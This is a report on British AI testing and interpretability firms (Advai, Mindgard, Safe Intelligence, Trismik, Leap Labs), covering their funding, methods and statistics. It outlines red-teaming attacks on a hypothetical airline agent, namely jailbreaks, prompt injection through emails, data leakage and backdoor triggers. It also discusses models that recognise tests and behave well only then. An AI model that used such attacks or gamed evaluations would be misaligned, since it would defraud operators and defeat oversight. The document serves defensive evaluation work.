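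The objection to relying on defence is that a dominant customer ends up choosing the research. DASA, Dstl, the Royal Navy and the Defence AI Centre all answer to the Ministry of Defence, and they mostly need help with recognising objects in images, making decisions faster and preventing enemy interference. Karner and colleagues expect defence organisations to dominate demand in this sector because of their large technology budgets. They also report a mismatch between assurance companies that concentrate on frontier models and buyers who need many other kinds of AI tested. A company that pursues defence contracts will get very good at testing object detectors, but may never have time to study whether an advanced model is deceiving its supervisors.

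Some evidence counts against this. Advai's leaders say their early work on attacks gave them a head start when large language models arrived. That is plausible, since searching for a worst-case input works in much the same way for text. The company worked with the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and in November 2025 it announced a collaboration with the Financial Conduct Authority to help financial firms test AI safely. It also sells monitoring and stress tests to businesses. But the Taskforce and the Authority are also public bodies, and neither project shows how much a bank or an insurer would pay Advai for testing without the government's involvement.

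DASA's early grants paid for new methods, so they show that public money can support research in a small London company. In the Arena, by contrast, the ministry is closer to buying a tool, and its stated aim is to adopt AI faster. Some of what Advai learns there could make weapons less likely to hit the wrong target, but it could equally help the ministry put autonomous drones into service sooner.

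The ministry may not always need a private supplier. In June 2026 the defence secretary and four other senior defence leaders wrote in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* that they would explore with the AI Security Institute how to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Advai could win some of that work. But if the institute builds the tools itself, Britain will have the domestic capability Sully asked for, and Advai will face a competitor that doesn't need to make a profit.

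## Mindgard and other university spin-outs that test AI systems

Like Advai, Mindgard attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, but its advertised customers are financial firms, drug makers, games companies and other businesses rather than the armed forces. It came out of a Lancaster University research group that Peter Garraghan, a professor of computer science, still runs. That makes it a useful case for seeing how much a testing company owes to university research and who pays for that research.

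### From Lancaster to Boston

Garraghan says in Entrepreneur UK's *Is AI Security the Next Frontier in Tech?* that he officially founded the company in May 2022 with the university's support. Companies House's *People for MINDGARD LTD (14120558)* shows that Neeraj Suri, who was also a Lancaster professor, was a second director from the start. Mindgard at first offered consultancy alongside its software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mindgard*, a profile from a government-funded programme that helps academics turn cybersecurity research into businesses.

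Mindgard was already based in London by its first funding round in 2023. Investors and managers gradually took over roles from the academics. Suri left the board on 18 August 2023, the day a representative of the investment firm IQ Capital joined it. A partner at the American firm .406 Ventures became a director in December 2024. In October 2025 James Brear, who had run the security company Swimlane, became chief executive, and Mindgard opened a US headquarters in Boston. Garraghan became chief science officer, which Mindgard (2025) said would let him concentrate on long-term research. The company raised another $30 million in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026) described it as independent of the university.

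### What the university still supplies

The two organisations still share people. Garraghan's laboratory, SEAL, listed ten doctoral students in June 2026, two of them founding engineers at Mindgard. An advertisement for new students, in Lancaster University's *Current PhD Opportunities*, mentions possible jobs at the company. Its suggested topics include detecting attacks on running AI systems and finding AI systems hidden inside an organisation, and Mindgard sells products for both. PhD researchers also keep adding to the company's library of attacks, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

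Mindgard told the start-up magazine Maddyness that grants funded a lot of its initial research. The laboratory has won more than £14 million from outside funders since 2016, though that also covers work on subjects such as the energy use of computers. The funding continued after the company started. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* describes a research award that Garraghan commented on while he was also Mindgard's chief executive. This is normal for a spin-out, but it means that customers pay for the product, while grants paid for much of the early research behind it.

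TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Mindgard had a deal giving it the intellectual property of 18 doctoral researchers at Lancaster University. Neither side appears to have published the contract, so outsiders don't know how long it lasts, what the university gets in return or what the students agreed to.

The university's rules would allow such a deal, but the rights would not transfer automatically. Under Lancaster University's *IP Policy* (2019), still in use in 2026, students own what they create. The university requires them to hand over their rights in some cases, for example if it pays them a stipend or if they build on inventions by its staff. The advertised studentships include a stipend, so they would normally meet the first condition. If a student refuses, the university may remove them from a funded project. Once the university holds the rights, its agreements with third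 parties determine who ends up with them. The rights would therefore probably pass from the student to the university and then to Mindgard.

The same policy limits what Mindgard could keep secret. Authors own the copyright in their papers and theses, and the university promises not to suppress results, although it can ask for a delay for a patent application. A student could probably publish a new attack while Mindgard got the software that carries it out. Students who hand over their rights get at least 70% of the university's net revenue from the invention, unless they hold shares in the company that uses it.

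The number 18 is harder to explain, because only about half of the ten students on the laboratory's list describe work on AI security. It may include former students, unfilled places or students in other groups.

### How automated red-teaming works

Suppose an airline has an AI support agent that can read customers' emails, look up their bookings and refund up to £200. An automated red team first finds out which model the agent uses, what instructions it has, which documents it reads and what its tools can do. Mindgard calls this reconnaissance and says it helps the software concentrate on likely routes of attack, instead of producing "large volumes of generic test results".

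The software then chooses tests from the company's library, which Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* says covers hundreds of attack scenarios. The main classes are listed below.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible result at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Talks the model out of its safeguards, sometimes over a long conversation | The agent writes abuse in the airline's name |
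| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in something the system reads | An email triggers a refund that nobody approved |
| Data leakage | Gets the system to reveal private information | A stranger learns when a passenger will be away |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a filter misreads it | A forged receipt passes the checks |
| Model extraction | Imitates a model by collecting its answers | A rival gets a cheap copy of the agent |
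| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger before the customer installs the model | The agent behaves normally until the trigger appears |

Next the software runs the tests, usually several times each, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. It then assesses the responses. Some checks are easy, such as whether a refund went through. Deciding whether a reply is abusive or gives away too much takes judgement, and the software generally uses another language model for that.

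Ranking the findings requires knowing how much harm each failure would do. If one attack obtains a refund in 2% of attempts, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails can expect 20 refunds, worth up to £4,000. Another attack might produce a rude reply 60% of the time, which would put it first in a list sorted by success rate, even though it would only embarrass the airline.

The airline could fix this by rewriting the agent's instructions, filtering incoming emails or having a person approve every refund. Human approval is slow, but it is the only one of these that still works if an attacker completely controls the model. The red team then repeats the successful attacks, tries variations on them and checks that honest customers can still get refunds. The airline needs another round of testing whenever it adds a tool or its supplier updates the model.

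The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance, divides the work into eight phases but follows much the same process. Mindgard sorts its findings into the risk categories of both OWASP and MITRE, an American research organisation, so that customers can report against both.

### The model and the application around it

Garraghan borrowed his approach from ordinary software security, where testers read a program's code and also attack it while it runs. In Pulse 2.0's *Mindgard*, he says the product tests the language model together with the retrieval system that looks up documents for it "and all the other components". The aim is to find weaknesses that appear only in use.

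An application can be more or less secure than the model it uses. The airline's model may refuse every direct request for a free refund but treat a sentence in a retrieved email as an instruction from the airline. On the other hand, a model that anyone can talk into promising £10,000 does less harm if the payment system rejects anything above £200. The airline therefore can't tell from the model's score alone whether its agent is secure.

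Mindgard's own discoveries support the same conclusion. *Mindgard raises USD $30 million to boost AI security* (Bacudo, 2026) gives three examples: a flaw that let attackers run code in Cursor, an AI code editor; a flaw in how Google's Antigravity decides which workspaces to trust; and failures of ChatGPT's safeguards on images. The first two appear to be mostly flaws in the software around the model. The company says it has publicly disclosed more than 150 vulnerabilities. These disclosures are a real contribution to security, mostly for users of the affected software, although other developers may recognise the same mistakes in their own products.

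Testing from outside may show that the agent paid a fraudulent refund without showing which component to repair. It can also lose real money if an attack on the live system succeeds. Testers can avoid this by using a copy with fake bookings, but the copy may have different permissions from the original.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts to get a refund and none works. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

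(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the test is compatible with any rate from zero to about 1%.

One per cent sounds safe, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or 99.3%

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. The table shows what the same attacker would find with the same test at three possible rates.

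| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 tests find nothing | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 5% |

The airline can't tell the second row from the third with 300 tests. It would need about 29,200 tests without a successful attack to be 95% confident that an attacker with 500 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding. No human team would run that many by hand, which is a strong argument for automation. The airline can also limit an attacker's attempts. If it blocks an account after ten suspicious emails, an attack with a 1% success rate per email works only about 10% of the time, though a determined fraudster will open more accounts.

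### Attackers adapt and judges make mistakes

*p* is an average over whichever attacks the tester chose, though the calculation treats it as a fixed property of the system. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 kinds of attack, each tried ten times. Twenty-nine never work, and one works 20% of the time. There is an 11% chance that all ten tries of the working attack fail and the airline gets a clean report. An attacker who discovers the working attack has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

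Real attackers also learn from near misses and invent attacks that no library contains. Gray Swan, an American competitor of Mindgard, pays people to do this, with $300,000 in prizes for new tactics against leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Mindgard says its own attacks adapt to what they find, which should help it imitate such attackers.

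Automated judges can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that worked. Suppose the testing software makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will report 90 real problems and 198 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its reports are wrong. The conference abstract *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes sorting out such false alarms as a separate problem when machines generate findings in bulk. Missed successes are worse because they make the system look safer than it is. If the judge recognises only half of them, 300 attempts with no reported successes put the upper limit on the attack success rate near 2%, rather than the 1% implied by a judge that misses nothing.

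Software for sending attacks is no longer scarce, either. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) compares the features of 16 tools, ten of them open source, including products from Nvidia and Microsoft. It has no test scores, so it can't show whether Mindgard finds more faults than a free tool would. Larger companies have been buying the makers of these tools. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, the most-followed open-source tool on the list, and two of Mindgard's five commercial rivals also belong to bigger firms. Independence may become one of Mindgard's better selling points, since a customer that uses an OpenAI model might not want OpenAI's subsidiary to test it.

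### Safe Intelligence and proof

Safe Intelligence is a spin-out from Imperial College London, founded in 2021 by Alessio Lomuscio, a professor there, and led by Steven Willmott as chief executive. Its main method is formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a defined range causes failure, rather than searching for failures. UKTN (2025) gives lending as one use. A bank might want proof that small errors in an applicant's recorded income could never change the decision.

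One common way to verify a network is to calculate the highest and lowest values that each part of it can produce. Suppose a camera system reports a van whenever its score is above zero, and *d* is how much somebody darkens the picture, from 0 to 1. The score starts at 1.5, one part of the network adds 3*d*, and another subtracts 2*d*. Taken separately, the first part adds at least 0 and the second subtracts at most 2, so the score can't fall below −0.5. This doesn't prove that the system will always report the van, because it would miss the van at a score of −0.5.

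But the two extremes can't happen together, since one needs *d* = 0 and the other *d* = 1. The software can split the range in half and recalculate the lowest possible score for each half. For *d* from 0 to 0.5, it is 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. For *d* from 0.5 to 1, it is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. Both are above zero, so no amount of darkening in the range can hide the van. A real network has millions of parts, and the software may have to split the range into so many pieces that it runs out of time. It then reports "unknown", which doesn't mean the network is unsafe.

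Attacks and proofs together give a range for robust accuracy, because a weak search for attacks makes it look too high and unfinished proofs make it look too low. For the invented vehicle detector, a search found no damaging change for 350 of 1,000 pictures. If a verifier proved 290 of those safe, the true robust accuracy would lie between 29% and 35%.

The company's research includes a method called H²V for checking rotation, changes of size and movement within the picture, according to a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The general idea is to thread one long line through all the combinations of these changes, so that the software has to search in only one direction. It then uses a limit on how quickly the score *g* can change between two points *s* and *t* on the line, known as a Hölder condition:

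|*g*(*s*) − *g*(*t*)| ≤ *H* × |*s* − *t*|^*α*

Suppose *H* is 2 and *α* is 1/3, a typical value when the line covers three kinds of change. If the score at a tested point is 0.6, it can't reach zero within 0.027 of that point, because 2 × 0.027^(1/3) = 0.6, so one test rules out failure on that stretch of the line. But if *H* is really 3, the test rules out failure only within 0.008, and there could be one between 0.008 and 0.027 away. According to AI Engineer, the company's proofs hold only under specified conditions, which presumably include a limit of this kind.

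The customer also has to define the range. That is fairly easy for rotation or a 1% error in income, but nobody can specify every picture that a person would recognise as a van in fog. Model size is another limit. Safe Intelligence said in 2025 that it had validated image models with up to 300 million parameters, which is large for verification, but the largest language models have well over a thousand times as many.

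When the company raised money in February 2025, its lead investor, Amadeus Capital Partners, said that some of its techniques would apply to language models later. In 2026 the company opened early access to a different kind of product, Spec27, which generates tests from a customer's description of how an AI agent should behave. Spec27 is easy to adopt because it works through the same access points as an ordinary user and doesn't need the model's code. But because it can't see inside the model, it can only test it, not prove anything about it. Customers want help with language models and agents, and the company's most distinctive research can't yet provide it at the scale of those systems.

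### Trismik and adaptive exams

Trismik, a University of Cambridge spin-out, measures how good language models are, using methods from human intelligence testing. Rebekka Mikkola runs the company, and the Cambridge professor Nigel Collier is its chief scientist, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper, the law firm that advised on the spin-out. Trismik launched publicly in September 2025. Tech.eu's *Cambridge spin-out Trismik raises £2.2M to redefine AI evaluation* (2025) points out that many leading models were by then scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks, so those tests could barely distinguish between them.

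Trismik uses item response theory, which puts models and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

The chance of a right answer, *P*, is 50% if the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, and 95% if the question is three points too easy. The information a question gives about the model's ability is *P* × (1 − *P*), which is 0.25 for the well-matched question and 0.045 for the easy one. An adaptive test therefore gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, until it has enough information. The margin of error, here one standard error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 45 well-matched questions or 246 easy ones.

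The savings can therefore be large, but the company's figures need careful reading. The news digest Particle.news' *Trismik Raises £2.2M for Adaptive LLM Evaluation Platform* reports that, in the company's own early results, about 8.5% of the questions produced nearly the same ranking of models as the full tests, at up to 95% lower cost. That is about 12 times fewer questions and up to 20 times less money, whereas Cambridge Enterprise's *Helping AI engineers evaluate generative models up to 180x faster* gives a speed-up of up to 180 times. These figures can't all describe the same comparison, though each may be the best case for some test.

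Adaptive testing also doesn't help if the question bank is too easy, because there are no harder questions to select. The method depends on the assumption that a model that answers hard questions will answer easy ones of the same kind. But a model may have odd gaps, such as misreading one clause of a refund policy, and the test will skip the simple questions that would reveal them. Missing such a gap matters a lot to the airline, though little to a developer choosing between two models.

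The University of Cambridge says the platform scores factual accuracy, bias and toxicity as well as general skill. Asking fewer questions makes this testing cheaper but doesn't change what the questions measure. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly track general ability, and shorter versions of those benchmarks would track it too.

### Outside attackers and a model's own harmful tendencies

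A security tester and a researcher looking for a model's own harmful tendencies both search for situations that bring out bad behaviour. They can share software for generating those situations, running agents in copies of real systems, and judging the results. Their work perhaps overlaps most on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves well until a planted trigger appears, much as a model that had learned a harmful aim might behave well until it got a chance to act. A method for finding unknown triggers could help with both problems, though a learned aim may have no single trigger to find. Mapping an agent's tools also helps with both, because it shows how much harm the agent could do.

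The statistics carry over less well. A model with a harmful tendency doesn't need an attacker, so it could go wrong on any ordinary task. If agents do something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and a company runs a million tasks a day, it should expect ten incidents a day. Even a set of 29,200 random tests would miss the behaviour about three times in four.

The 1% limit also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. That is usually a fair assumption for a badly designed email filter, which can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, but a capable model may be able to. If it detects 270 of the 300 attempts as tests and behaves well in those, only the other 30 are informative, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If it detects all 300, the result provides no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

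A proof would avoid this problem because it covers every input in the range, whether or not the model recognises a test. But nobody has yet expressed "the agent is deceiving its operator" as a property that software could verify in a large language model. Trismik's approach, by contrast, relies on questions about a model's behaviour, which a deceptive model could simply answer well.

SEAL's *News & Updates* (2026) lists AI safety as a research theme separate from offensive and defensive AI, and one of the laboratory's first-year students is exploring how interpretability could help defend AI agents. Examining a model's internals is one possible way to deal with models recognising that they are being tested, and the student's project is closer to that approach than most of what Mindgard advertises to security teams.

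## Leap Labs and the sale of interpretability

In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a set of words that made OpenAI's language models behave abnormally. They were fellows of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each as a point in a many-dimensional space. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they were sorting these points into clusters when the same strange tokens kept turning up near the centre of the whole set.

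One of them was "SolidGoldMagikarp". Tokens of this kind could make GPT-3 insult the user, and many made it give different answers to the same prompt at a setting where the answer should never change. In 2024, Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* traced such faults to developers choosing a model's vocabulary separately from its training text. A token can then be in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training, so the model never learns what to do with it. Rumbelow and Watkins found the fault by looking at how the models store words. A tester who typed ordinary questions would probably have missed it, so the discovery was a good advertisement for interpretability.

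### A plan to explain every model

Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded Leap Labs the same year, with a seed grant for an organisation whose commercial work would sustain long-term research, according to ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*. In its founding post, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a model, ideally with its training data, and explain what the model had learned. The engine was supposed to assume very little about a model's design, so that a hospital could use it on software that reads scans, a bank on software that scores loans, and both could keep using it when they replaced their models.

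The company expected regulation to help. It predicted that governments and companies would start auditing powerful models, and it wanted those audits to use its methods. It also planned to show publicly how fragile such models were, and eventually to put a safety system "in the pipeline of every leading AI lab". It described using AI for scientific progress as an "important side quest".

Readers of the post asked how the company would make money. Rumbelow answered that it would probably sell access to the engine through an API, with free or cheap access for some researchers, or it might give the code away and charge for a hosted version. When asked whether Leap would become a public benefit corporation, Rumbelow wrote, "We're looking into it!"

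Other readers worried about what the research would lead to, and one thought the company's principles could justify work that looks like safety research but makes AI more capable. Rumbelow accepted that understanding a model better may help people improve it, but expected most improvements to be specific to that model. For example, a developer might learn that a model is biased in one subject and needs more varied data there, which wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model of another kind.

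Another reader said the side quest might be "safety washing", and had the same doubt about a lot of alignment research, including their own. They argued that basic insights into AI can make it more capable as well as safer, and could think of hardly any useful scientific knowledge that had come from interpretability. Rumbelow replied that Leap wanted to make discoveries with narrow models, not general-purpose ones, and pointed to earlier research, including DeepMind's work in pure mathematics. The reader agreed that narrow systems weren't a worry, but was less sure about the methods developed for them.

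Rumbelow's reply answers most of the worry about capabilities, because a model trained only on crop data won't turn into a general-purpose one. It also weakens the case for counting the scientific work as safety research, since few people fear a crop model will escape human control.

### Pictures of what a model has learned

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, describe a way to see what an image classifier takes a class to be. The software starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the model considers every class about equally likely. It then changes the pixels step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

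loss = −*h*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)

Here *x* is the picture, *h*(*x*) is the model's score for the chosen class, and *r*(*x*) is a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels. The software also rotates, shifts and resizes the picture at random during the search. Without the penalty and these random changes, the search tends to produce visual noise that the model scores highly but people can't interpret. The finished picture is the model's "prototype" of the class.

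A picture might still earn its high score in a way that no photograph would. Tagade and Rumbelow therefore compared the activity that prototypes produced inside the network with the average for 100 real photographs of the same class, in each of 11 classes. On ResNet-18, a standard image model, the correlation was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. By this measure, prototypes were slightly more typical of their class than individual photographs were. They acknowledge, though, that someone could construct a picture that scores highly but has none of the class's features.

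The prototype for "academic gown" showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the model would recognise gowns less often on people with darker skin. They collected 50 pictures of each group from the internet, and the model was right about 72.5% of the lighter-skinned people and 60% of the darker-skinned people. This is weak evidence, because a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. (72.5% of 50 isn't a whole number, so the groups probably weren't exactly that size.) However, they then found that light-skinned people were over-represented in the training pictures. The prototype led them to a sensible check that a tester with a fixed set of pictures might not have thought of.

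A 2024 competition tested the method on faults the organisers had planted. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes an image model with four secret triggers. For example, a spoon anywhere in a picture could make it answer "lawn mower". Leap's entry identified the spoon, a carrot and a chair, but guessed a Christmas tree where the trigger was a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four triggers.

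Leap had to modify its method for the competition because simply maximising the score brought out the ordinary features of a lawn mower and hid the spoon. Its entrants warned that finding planted faults might be difficult at scale. The competition was also easier than auditing a real model, since entrants knew which classes had triggers. An auditor might have to examine a thousand classes without knowing whether any was faulty.

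### Which words changed the answer

Leap's next tool dealt with language models. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer may have little to do with the real cause. Leap Labs' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* introduced PIZZA, a free code library that estimates how much each word of a prompt affected the answer. It removes or replaces a word, runs the prompt again and measures how much the answer's probability or meaning has changed.

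In Leap's example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the user asks GPT-3.5 what John thinks is in the box. John has seen only the label, so the answer should be pencils, but the model got this wrong. PIZZA gave "apple" a score of 0.36 and the pieces of "pencils" only 0.09. The prompt also asked for an answer in one word, and "word" scored 0.31. Leap changed that instruction and got a better answer. One example can't show how often the scores identify the right cause, and an experienced user might have tried the same change without them.

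For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, testing every token takes 1,000 extra runs. PIZZA can reduce that by removing large chunks first, then testing smaller pieces of only the chunks that matter. This takes far fewer runs if a few words determine the answer, but it can take 4,000 or more if every word matters.

PIZZA needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on closed models such as ChatGPT, although it has to use GPT-2's method of splitting text into tokens. Leap suggested that lies, invented facts or hidden messages might produce unusual patterns in the scores. A reliable sign of deception would be very valuable to safety researchers, but Leap offered this only as an idea for future work.

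### From side quest to main business

The founding post had called science a side quest, but in the PIZZA post Leap introduced itself as a company that uses interpretability to speed up scientific discovery. A Leap Labs job advertisement used almost the same words.

The interest was much older. According to Leap Labs' careers page, Rumbelow was building AI for pathology in 2019 and found that the models sometimes "knew things that she didn't". The prototype paper also mentions that people could learn something new about data by studying a model that outperforms them.

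Rumbelow gave the fullest explanation in an essay from May 2025, *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that most AI tools for science learn from published papers, many of which are wrong, and that these tools may produce convincing new papers with subtle errors. A model trained on measurements avoids that problem, though it depends entirely on the quality of the data. If such a model diagnoses cancer better than a pathologist, Rumbelow wants to know which patterns it uses that the pathologist has missed.

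The commercial case was also easier to make. At a start-up competition in 2025, Leap Labs said that research teams were losing trillions of dollars because they couldn't fully explore their data. It planned to start with agriculture and materials, partly because companies such as Bayer work on both crops and medicines, so sales to the crop division might lead to sales to the medicines division. But sales had hardly begun. Leap reported two discoveries, 11 scientific collaborations and negotiations over its first industry pilot.

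A shortage of customers for the original plan may have contributed, though Rumbelow's published reasons are about science. The founding post relied on regulation, but the law gave few companies a reason to buy explanations. New York's law on hiring tools required auditors to compare selection rates, which they could do without explaining the model. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun, and Leap Labs, as a seed-stage company, needed something it could sell.

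### The Discovery Engine's benchmark

The Discovery Engine, which Leap introduced in 2025, takes a table of data and an outcome the scientist wants to understand. It cleans the data, trains several kinds of model from scratch and keeps the one that predicts best. It then extracts patterns from that model. A pattern is a set of conditions that goes with an unusual outcome, such as "heavy rain and sandy soil go with short roots". Patterns with strong support in the data count as "discoveries", while those that the model extrapolates beyond the data count as "hypotheses" for new experiments. According to *The Discovery Engine* (2025), the system needs hundreds of samples.

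*Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) compared the engine with the best models from five published studies. The researchers, who all worked at Leap, prepared each dataset to match the original study and ran the engine on the same outcomes.

| Dataset | Measure | Original study | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C in blood tests | Accuracy | 91.5% | 97.7% |
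| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
| Climate beliefs, four outcomes | Average R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone pollution, 15 outcomes | Average R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 89.1% | 89.3% |

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. According to the abstract, the engine matched or beat earlier predictions "in each case". That is true of these averages but not of every outcome. The engine did slightly worse on two of the four climate outcomes and clearly worse on one of the 15 ozone outcomes, where R² fell from 0.32 to 0.24. On hearing loss, it gave two more correct answers per thousand people but did worse on a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk (0.895 against 0.947).

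The result for concrete looks too good. The original error was 3.26 megapascals and the engine's was 0.28, but Foxabbott and colleagues give no unit for the second figure. The engine rescales data automatically, so the 0.28 may be in rescaled units, and then the two figures can't be compared. If it is in megapascals, the engine made the error more than 11 times smaller, and somebody should check whether any test data leaked into training.

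The patterns matter more to a scientist than the scores. In the hepatitis data, the engine found that people with a high level of one liver enzyme (AST) and a middling level of another (ALP) were very likely to have the disease. A middling ALP level on its own went with a lower risk. Someone who examined one enzyme at a time would miss this combination, which Foxabbott and colleagues suggest may be an unknown interaction. In the hearing data, the engine mainly reproduced known links with lead and vitamin E, which is reassuring.

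They report that the engine took a few hours to do work that had taken the original researchers weeks or months. The comparison favours the engine, because the original researchers also had to choose the question and, in some cases, assemble the data.

### Why a search for patterns finds false ones

For each dataset, the paper shows one pattern out of many and gives its p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if the pattern isn't real. It describes no correction for the number of patterns the engine examined. Researchers conventionally accept a finding when *p* is below 0.05. Suppose that software tests 1,000 patterns and none of them is real. It should still expect:

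1,000 × 0.05 = 50 findings

All 50 would be false. If the data also contained 20 real patterns and the software detected 16 of them, the scientist would get a list of 66 findings, about three-quarters of them false, with no way to tell which.

A search for combinations can involve far more than 1,000 patterns. A table with 30 columns, each divided into ten ranges, has 435 pairs of columns and 100 combinations of ranges for each pair, or 43,500 possible patterns with two conditions. At a threshold of *p* < 0.05, chance alone would produce about 2,175 findings. Software that uses a trained model to choose which patterns to test has the same problem, because the model may have learned some of the same coincidences.

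One reader of Rumbelow's essay had asked how the company decided which patterns were significant. Leap Labs' *discovery-engine*, its guide to the 2026 product, gives a better answer than the benchmark paper. It says that the current version of the engine, called Disco, checks each pattern on held-out data, meaning rows it kept out of the search. A coincidence in one set of rows is unlikely to recur in another.

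Disco also corrects the p-values to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports. The guide doesn't name the procedure. In the most common one, the software sorts the p-values of all *m* tests from smallest to largest and finds the longest list whose last member, in position *k*, satisfies:

*p* ≤ (*k* / *m*) × *q*

Here *q* is the share of false findings that the scientist will tolerate. With 1,000 tests and *q* at 5%, the largest p-value on a list of ten findings can't exceed 10/1,000 × 0.05 = 0.0005. A pattern with *p* = 0.03, which would pass an ordinary test, probably wouldn't make the list.

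A scientist can undo some of this protection by running Disco 20 times with different outcomes or columns and reporting only the best result, since each correction covers only one run. The held-out rows also come from the same dataset as the rest, so a faulty sensor would affect both.

Correct statistics can't make a finding interesting, either. Leap warns customers to remove columns that restate the outcome, and gives the example of a drug safety database in which "death" predicts that a side effect was "serious". Correct statistics also can't show that one thing causes another. Another reader of the essay pointed out that Leap's approach assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model and the model to the world. This reader thought that both assumptions usually fail, and recommended testing the method on artificial data with known causes. Leap could publish such a test fairly cheaply,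 and buyers would learn more from it than from another comparison of prediction scores.

### What Disco costs

Disco is free for anyone who lets Leap publish the results. Private runs use credits, and the free plan includes ten a month. A researcher's subscription costs $49 a month for 500 credits, a team of five pays $199 a month for 2,000, and extra credits cost $10 per hundred. A laboratory can pay these prices without asking anyone's permission, but Leap needs a lot of customers, since 1,000 researcher subscriptions would bring in only $588,000 a year.

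Disco checks whether a finding is new by using language models to compare it with published papers. Public runs always include this check, but customers have to switch it on for private runs. This matters because a statistically sound finding can already be well known.

Leap wrote the guide largely for AI agents that analyse data for people, and instructs them to run Disco before doing their own analysis. Agents that can already write statistical code are both possible users of Disco and competitors to it. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a rival system from the American company Edison Scientific, in which agents work for up to 12 hours, write an average of 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers per run. Disco's advantage, if it has one, is that it searches systematically and doesn't depend on an agent thinking of the right question. Scientists also have free alternatives. An ecologist who read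 Rumbelow's essay was shocked that one of Leap's partner laboratories would normally have spent months scrolling through Excel, because free statistical software had been common in ecology for a decade.

A Disco customer buys a list of patterns and may never look at the model behind them. Interpretability is now a step in producing that list, and the model is usually too small and specialised to worry a safety researcher.

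### Back to language models

Rumbelow still does research on language models. In May 2026 the post *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning* presented a method that needs little computing to find the features a language model uses, such as a unit of meaning for sadness or for computer code. Researchers usually look for these by training a sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of computing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's internal activity from a small number of features at a time.

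Exemplar partitioning skips that training. As the language model reads text, the software records the model's internal activity as a series of points. The first point becomes an "exemplar". Each later point joins an existing exemplar's region if it lies within a set distance of that exemplar, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. A smaller distance produces more and narrower regions. The software stops when new text rarely produces a new region. A researcher can then read the passages that fall in a region and see what they have in common.

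On a test of 500 concepts in a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Rumbelow's method scored 0.881, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A standard sparse autoencoder scored 0.755, and the best sparse autoencoder scored 0.911. Rumbelow's method used about 3.6 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 4 billion or so used to train the standard autoencoder. That could help academics and small companies, who can't afford to train autoencoders for large models. But the score doesn't show that the method works as well on a frontier model.

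The regions also depend on the order in which the software reads the text, because the first point to arrive becomes the exemplar. A reader raised the deeper problem that a concept such as happiness might be split between a region about sunshine and another about food. Rumbelow replied that the model might really store happiness in two places, and that forcing it into one would only make the result look tidier. Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect. Rumbelow described the first such experiments as "by no means conclusive yet".

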